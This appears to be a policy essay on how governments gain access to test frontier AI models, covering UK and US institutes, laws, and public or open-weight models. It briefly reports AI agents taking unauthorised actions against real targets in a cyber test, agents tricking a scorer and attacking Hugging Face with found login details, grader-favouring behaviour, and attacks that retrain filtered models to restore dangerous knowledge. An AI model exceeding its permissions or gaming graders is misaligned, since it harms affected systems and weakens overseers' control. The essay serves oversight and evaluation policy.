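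Britain's AISI was able to test Mythos 5 even though the model was otherwise limited to selected American organisations, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). But those tests included the cyber evaluation in which agents acted against real targets. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cyber evaluations.

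### The model that AISI did not test

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

That restriction can't be the whole explanation, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar one. Anthropic may have become wary of outside hacking tests after the incident. It may also have been following the US government's wishes. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, says that Anthropic limited AISI's access after a request from the White House. The request became public more than three weeks after the release, but officials could have made it earlier. Pressure from Washington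 seems the more likely explanation because Anthropic itself referred to the US government, but neither party has confirmed it.

AISI could still use Fable 5.1, which has the same weights and is on general sale. But Fable's safeguards make it a poor substitute. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed questions on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who asked Fable 5 for help with hacking might have measured Opus instead. The safeguards can also affect ordinary work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that they lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, by about five percentage points, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

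AISI also lacked access to Mythos 5.1 at an unfortunate time. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs with the model, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5, but cautioned that the test does not predict how the model behaves in the real world. AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave on its own computers and was well placed to check whether Mythos 5.1 was better, but without access it had only Anthropic's figures.

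In the same week, OpenAI published AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra in its system card. Britain's access therefore differed between two American companies that released their best models within days of each other.

### America first, then Britain

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If that was the policy, it had not stopped AISI from testing Astra earlier that month.

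A government can reasonably want to go first, because if a model can find unknown flaws in software, early access lets that government repair its own systems before anyone else learns of them. But if American agencies used all 30 days and AISI then needed one to two weeks for a standard round, the company would have to hold the model for 37 to 44 days. If the company instead released the model as soon as the Americans finished, AISI would have no time to test it before release. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, but the request ruled that out.

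Washington soon reversed the policy, the Telegraph reported on 11 October, and the British government confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but also that a country that relied on others' technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

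AISI seems to have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on AISI's tests in the system card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November. AISI had access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the model's system card on 17 November.

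AISI got an important result in those four days. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model broke in on all 12 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

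The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, and says the institute expects to test other companies' models in future. The omission of other companies may be due to timing, though Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests. Either way, Britain could not yet tell from these results whether Anthropic's models were as good at breaking into a well-defended network.

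When companies release new models every two months or so, even a short dispute can make government testers miss a whole generation. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable released model for only 69 days, until Mythos 5.2 replaced it. Diplomacy may have restored Britain's access within weeks, but if AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 later, it missed that model entirely.

### The American centre's own troubles

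American testers don't need a foreign government's permission, but they depend on their own government's support. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says CAISI has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. Other staff have left too, and the centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of AISI's. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

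Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could change or play down inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

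The hopeful view has some merit. CAISI had little part in the June restrictions on Anthropic. A direct line to the White House could give it a larger part next time and make its requests harder for companies to ignore.

The White House may still learn as much as it did before publication ended, since it can read the unpublished reports. Congress, foreign governments and outside researchers lose more. Officials lose too, because outsiders can't point out mistakes in reports they haven't seen. And if experienced testers keep leaving, CAISI may have excellent access but too few people who can use it.

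### What the law can compel

AISI has relied on companies' consent, and CAISI mostly has too. The European Commission has a stronger position because Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check that the developer is complying with the law when the developer's documents do not settle the matter, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The article does not mention weights or activations, so a developer might dispute how much access it must give.

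A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers.

The EU AI Act applies to models that developers place on the European market and largely excludes research and testing before that point, so it is better suited to examining a model after release than to getting access to it beforehand. It does give the Commission some early warning, because developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

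California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 has similar requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It was due to take effect in January 2027.

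Neither state law gives officials a right to test a model. They instead receive the developer's own account, though an incident report could help testers decide where to look. SB 53 also covers models used only inside a company, which the AI Act mostly leaves out. These laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

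Britain has promised legislation but not passed any. Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a private member's bill that would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor possible precursors to it. Even if Parliament passed the bill, its ban on development in Britain would not help AISI test a model made in San Francisco.

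### When the company is in another country

A government's main power over a foreign developer is that it can keep the developer out of its market. This power may work well for a product the company wants to sell there, but it works badly for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

Lawmakers could partly close this gap by defining a model by its weights rather than its product name. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, a regulator could then argue that it has the right to examine both if the company sells either one. The company might respond by selling neither in that country, which would seriously harm both sides. Britain would have less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller.

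A harder case arises when the company's own government forbids it to comply. In June, according to Bloomberg, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. If the Commission had demanded one of them then, Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking American law and paying a European fine.

When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU updated a law that forbade European companies to comply with them. Many large companies, including the oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. An American AI company, whose offices, data centres and most senior staff are in the United States, would have even more reason to obey the US government.

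A legal power could still help in less extreme cases by making it harder for a company to refuse quietly and giving it an argument to use with its own government. In September Anthropic could leave AISI out without breaking any British law, and neither it nor the Americans had to explain the decision in public. If the law had required companies to give reasons, ministers would at least have known whether they needed to persuade Anthropic or the White House.

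Britain regained its access through persuasion. Part of its appeal is that AISI is useful to the companies and American officials who can shut it out. It finds flaws that the companies want to fix, and it runs tests that the officials may want to compare with their own. This makes Britain's access more secure, but a country new to testing would have little such protection.

### International bodies

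An international testing body would be in a weaker position than Britain because it would have no market of its own to close to developers and probably no frontier company on its territory. It could get access to a model only if both the developer and its host country agreed, and the United States might well refuse. Kommersant reports that President Trump has said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

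International testers can avoid relying on developers for access by choosing open-weight models, which they can test without permission. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint exercise for an international network in November 2024, they tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. That let them compare their methods, but it gave the network no information about the closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

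The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under agreements that states have signed, and its laboratories near Vienna analyse the samples its inspectors collect. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month. The IAEA's laboratories still worked, but they had no new samples from North Korea's sites. An international AI lab would face the same limit if a state blocked access to its companies.

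A treaty might make access more dependable if it were reciprocal. If American inspectors could examine Chinese models only while an international team, including Chinese experts, could examine American ones, each government would lose access to the other's models by closing its own companies to inspectors. Britain lacks this protection because it has no frontier models of comparable importance to offer in return. But a reciprocal treaty would require both governments to risk exposing some of their most valuable secrets to foreigners, and either could still withdraw, as North Korea did from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

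It would be easier for national institutes to do the tests and give the results to an international body. This would need much less trust, but the body would have only second-hand knowledge. It might also have trouble getting results from an institute that stopped publishing, as CAISI has.

### A public lab's suppliers

This record gives governments good reason to want access that nobody else can withdraw. A public lab would only partly provide it, because the lab would also depend on others. Most developers outside China train large models on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. The US government can restrict the sale of those chips much as it restricted Anthropic's models.

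In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The rule exempted 18 allies, including Britain but not Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters. An AI laboratory on the CERN site might therefore have had trouble getting enough chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

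However, losing a chip supplier is less sudden than losing access to a model. A lab can keep using the chips it has already installed, and nobody can remotely take back the weights of a model it has trained. But it would fall behind the leading companies. If they tripled their computing power every year, a lab that started level with them and could buy no more chips would have a third of their capacity after one year and a ninth after two. Its staff would still be learning how to train models, but on systems less and less like the private ones.

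A government lab's supply of staff may be less secure than its supply of chips, because it can buy chips before it needs them but can't hire people in advance who know this year's training methods. Engineers can also resign with a few weeks' notice, and the companies whose models the government is trying to understand are likely to offer them jobs. A lab in Europe would have to recruit partly from the United States, where many of the people with recent frontier experience work.

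## What public bodies learn from models they build or download

Switzerland has already done, on a small scale, what supporters of public labs propose. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model they had trained from scratch, mainly with public money. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips of a public supercomputer called Alps. The team published the weights, the code, checkpoints and the scripts that recreate the training data. Non-profit groups have trained other open models, and anyone can download the weights of stronger ones. A government can learn from all of these models without a company's permission, but it is less clear how much of what it learns also holds for Claude or GPT.

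### What the Swiss team learned from Apertus

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on memorisation that only a model's builders could have run. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, which can reveal private information or infringe copyright. The Swiss team tried to prevent this with a method called Goldfish loss. Ordinary training penalises bad predictions on every token, but Goldfish loss skips some tokens so that the model never learns to complete a whole passage. A fixed rule chooses which tokens to skip based on the 50 before them, so identical copies of a passage always have the same gaps.

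To test the method, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the model the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average was about 0.18, no better than for books outside the training data. But 22 of the 10,672 passages scored 0.7 or more. These came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that also appear all over the web in slightly different layouts. An extra line break could change which tokens the rule left out, so the model learned the tokens left out of one copy from another copy.

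An outsider can check whether a private model recites Shakespeare, but only someone who controls the training data can find out how many repetitions it takes for a model to memorise a passage. Given this result, officials could also usefully ask any company that says it has solved the problem of memorisation how its method handles near-copies.

The team also learned how a large training run goes wrong. A fault in the software that controls the chips slowed the run unpredictably, and another in the operating system crashed some machines. Switching to less precise arithmetic sped up training by about 26%, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the model's predictions got much worse and the team had to switch back. Lockwood thought this kind of practical experience would be "eye-opening" for a government. It could help an official judge a company's account of a failed run, although some of the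 faults came from Alps's particular chips and network.

The makers of Apertus have learned much less from it about the behaviour that most worries governments. The first version had none of the reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks that frontier models go through, so they could not watch a model start to favour what its grader rewards, as o3 did. They also chose not to train it to resist jailbreaks, because anyone who downloads the weights can undo that training.

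Apertus is also a long way from the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, estimates in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Part of the gap is deliberate, since the team left out text from websites that had opted out of AI training. Version 1.5, which can also handle images and audio, followed in July 2026. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the CSCS (2026) announcement that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

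### A complete training record

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes similarly full records for its Olmo models. It released the first, described in *OLMo* (2024), with its training data, logs and hundreds of checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model with 32 billion weights that performs nearly as well as the best open-weight models of its size on reasoning tests.

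With the training data, researchers can settle questions that weights alone leave open. Those who study reinforcement learning usually start with open-weight models whose training data are secret. Some found that a model improved as much from rewards unrelated to the right answer as from real ones. One explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test questions, so almost any further training helped it recall the answers. Ettinger and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with Olmo's earlier training data from their reinforcement learning data, so that any improvement would come from the reinforcement learning itself. AISI couldn't make a similar check on GPT-6 Astra's mathematics results.

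A government could also practise on Olmo by giving one team of testers the model's full record and another only its weights, then seeing which kinds of record help most in explaining its behaviour. The testers would then know what to ask companies for. If they couldn't explain a behaviour even with the whole record of a fairly small model, they would have little reason to expect to do better with a company's much larger archive.

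### AISI's own experiment with filtered data

AISI has already taken part in the kind of experiment that supporters of a public lab have in mind. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data makes the model safer, and whether an attacker can put the knowledge back. O'Brien, of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, led the training, and Casper, then at AISI, led the attacks.

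The researchers trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, software searched the data for 6,178 specialist terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI model, which kept the harmless ones. Even the most demanding filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

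On one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the most strictly filtered one scored 24%, about what guessing would give. Scores for general knowledge barely changed. The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining.

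The method's clear weakness was that a filtered model could still use the missing information if a prompt contained it. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous topics, helped with this, but none of the defences held against an attacker who both retrained the model and put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, which didn't work and often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

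The researchers could not have obtained these results by testing a finished private model, because they needed an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. Several companies have said they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the results. An official can now ask those companies whether they have tried retraining the model, and for how many steps.

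The table compares the computing used in the three projects, based on Ettinger and colleagues' assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The comparison is rough because the chips were not all the same.

| Model | Weights | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | What building it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | about 6 million | about $12 million | Planting texts to measure memorisation |
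| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | about 1.4 million | $2.75 million | Separating real learning from leaked test questions |
| Deep Ignorance | 6.9 billion | about 16,000 per model | about $31,000 per model | Comparing models with and without dangerous text |

These figures leave out salaries and most of the experiments that came before the final run. Swisscom (2025), the telecommunications company that helped fund Apertus, says CSCS used over 10 million chip-hours on Apertus and related models. A critic quoted by SwissCommunity put the cost of Apertus at ten million Swiss francs. All the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* came under a computing contract worth $476,000, or about half of one per cent of AISI's annual budget. The cheapest of the three projects produced the most useful result for a safety tester, and AISI got it through a partnership rather than a public lab.

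### Downloading a model instead of training one

A government that mainly wants to study the internals of a capable model can download one. Open weights give testers the activations and gradients, and let them fine-tune the model as often as they like. Testers can also work offline, so nobody else sees their questions. No company or foreign government can take back a copy the testers already have. Much of the evidence about tools for studying a model's internals, including *AuditBench*, comes from open-weight models.

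The best open-weight models are now quite close to the frontier. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these lags are much shorter than the two years estimated for Apertus, so downloading a strong model is a much better way to study its internals than building one.

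The gap with the companies' best work is probably larger than Raschka's three-month estimate, because that estimate leaves out unreleased models. It also rests on benchmark scores, which mostly measure ability. Two models with the same score can behave very differently when they face a task they can't solve honestly, so a study of Kimi's behaviour is only weak evidence about Claude's.

The biggest gap is the training record. Testers can't tell from the weights what data the model was trained on, what its graders rewarded or how many earlier versions failed a safety test. Some developers also withhold the base model. Alibaba did this with Qwen 3 32B, according to Ettinger and colleagues, so outsiders can't compare that model before and after post-training. At present, the models a government can get with a training record are weaker than the recent ones it can get without one.

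Open weights are also a less reliable long-term plan than they look, because a developer can stop publishing them at any time. The government's copy would then fall further behind with every new closed model.

### Which findings hold at the frontier

A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability. If the measured ability of the best models doubles at a steady rate, then

gap in ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

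In her speech as technology secretary, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) said that AI capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. At the faster rate, a model three months behind the leading one has about 60% of its ability, and a model two years behind has one sixty-fourth. At the slower rate, the figures are about 77% and one eighth. The calculation is crude, since abilities don't all improve together, but it shows why a fixed lag matters more as progress speeds up.

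Some findings, such as weaknesses in a method, should hold for larger models too. Goldfish loss's trouble with near-copies, for example, follows from how the method works. Other findings keep their direction but change in size. When the Swiss team trained small models on the same data as an earlier Olmo, their design needed 46% fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy at 1 billion weights, but only 30% fewer at 7 billion. The larger model was also less stable at the settings they had borrowed from Olmo, which may explain part of the drop. A government that saw only the 1-billion-weight result would have expected too much from the larger model.

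Sometimes a pattern seen in a smaller model disappears in a larger one. Near the end of pretraining, developers usually make the adjustments to the weights smaller and smaller, and the model tends to improve noticeably faster. This happened with the 8-billion-weight version of Apertus but not with the 70-billion one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that the adjustments to the larger model had been too small from the start, but they had no time to check. The result surprised them even though they had built both models, had all the records, and were comparing models less than ten times apart in size.

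Small models may also show no sign of an ability that larger ones have. Ettinger and colleagues note that models trained with little computing power often do no better than chance on mathematics and programming tests, which makes it hard to tell whether a change to the training has helped. They get round this by measuring how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, even when it would have answered something else:

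bits per byte = −log₂ *p*(correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model has to get every one right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, it will produce the full answer about 0.1% of the time. At 0.7 it will succeed about 3% of the time, and at 0.9 about 35%. As the model improves, the share of correct answers therefore stays near zero and then jumps, while bits per byte falls steadily. A public lab with small models could track bits per byte to anticipate some abilities.

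But the method needs a question with a known answer, and many of the most worrying behaviours can't be tested that way. OpenAI's agents were inclined to trick a scorer, but they could attack Hugging Face only because they were also skilled enough to find login details and work together. A model with 6.9 billion weights and the same inclination could not have acted on it, so researchers might never have noticed the inclination or thought to measure it.

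A small step between models can make a big difference. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, AISI's well-defended simulated network, but GPT-6.2 Astra, an update to Sol's successor GPT-6 Astra, did so every time. If AISI had been able to study only a model like Sol, however thoroughly, it would have had little reason to warn British organisations. GPT-6 Astra could also do far more reasoning than Sol without writing it down, so findings on how well monitors can follow Sol's written reasoning might overstate how well they could monitor either newer model.

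*Deep Ignorance* falls somewhere in between. O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size of model, and say that testing larger ones would help show how well filtering works as models improve. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, or find them with a search tool. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of harm. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

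A public lab could reduce these problems by training a series of models of different sizes and measuring how a property changes between them. The Olmo researchers used 25 models in this way to choose their tests. A trend across such a series would be better evidence about frontier models than a result from a single small model. But Apertus shows that a trend can fail to continue at the next larger size, and only someone with access to a larger model can check whether it has.

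### The price of staying close

A public lab would learn more about private models if its own models stayed close to them, but keeping up would be very expensive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies costs of about $17.6 billion. At that rate, Anthropic spends AISI's annual budget in about 11 hours. It has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's costs for the same quarter were about $21 billion, judging by the revenue and adjusted loss in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026).

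Both figures cover more than training, including the cost of serving customers, which a public lab could mostly avoid. Even if only a tenth of Anthropic's costs went on developing new models, that would be about $7 billion a year, or 80 times AISI's budget.

Public computing is also much smaller in scale. Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world, has 10,752 AI chips. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an essay from early 2024, notes that Meta alone expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's then-latest chips by the end of that year, while Stanford University had several hundred. It puts the cost of a planned national computing resource for American researchers at $2.6 billion over six years, an amount Anthropic now spends in about two weeks.

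These comparisons probably overstate what it would cost to stay a few months behind. Kimi is only about three months behind, even though Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimated in November that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A well-run public lab might therefore come fairly close for much less than Anthropic spends. But it would have to perform as well as some of China's best companies. Apertus, the strongest evidence so far of what a public project can do, started about two years behind.

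British advice and policy have moved away from trying to build frontier models. In 2023 Blair and Hague wanted a national laboratory close to the cutting edge. According to MLex's *UK should focus on AI deployment, not model training* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute advised Britain two years later to lead in using AI rather than compete with the United States, China and the Gulf states in training frontier models. The institute was mainly concerned with economic benefits, so its advice leaves open whether Britain should train smaller models for research.

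Kendall made a similar argument in April 2026, before Andy Burnham became prime minister. She said that AI sovereignty did not mean isolation, and that Britain should reduce its riskiest dependencies and make itself an indispensable partner to other countries. A new government fund, Sovereign AI, would invest £500 million in British AI companies and give them free computing time on the country's largest supercomputers. She counted AISI's testing among Britain's strengths and did not propose a state-built frontier model.

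Britain doesn't learn how a company trains its models just by owning part of it. But in return for the free computing time, it could ask companies to let AISI see their training data, checkpoints and failed runs, which American developers have mostly kept to themselves. Kendall did not suggest this. These companies' models would probably be weaker than Claude or GPT, but AISI's staff could follow their training from the first day.
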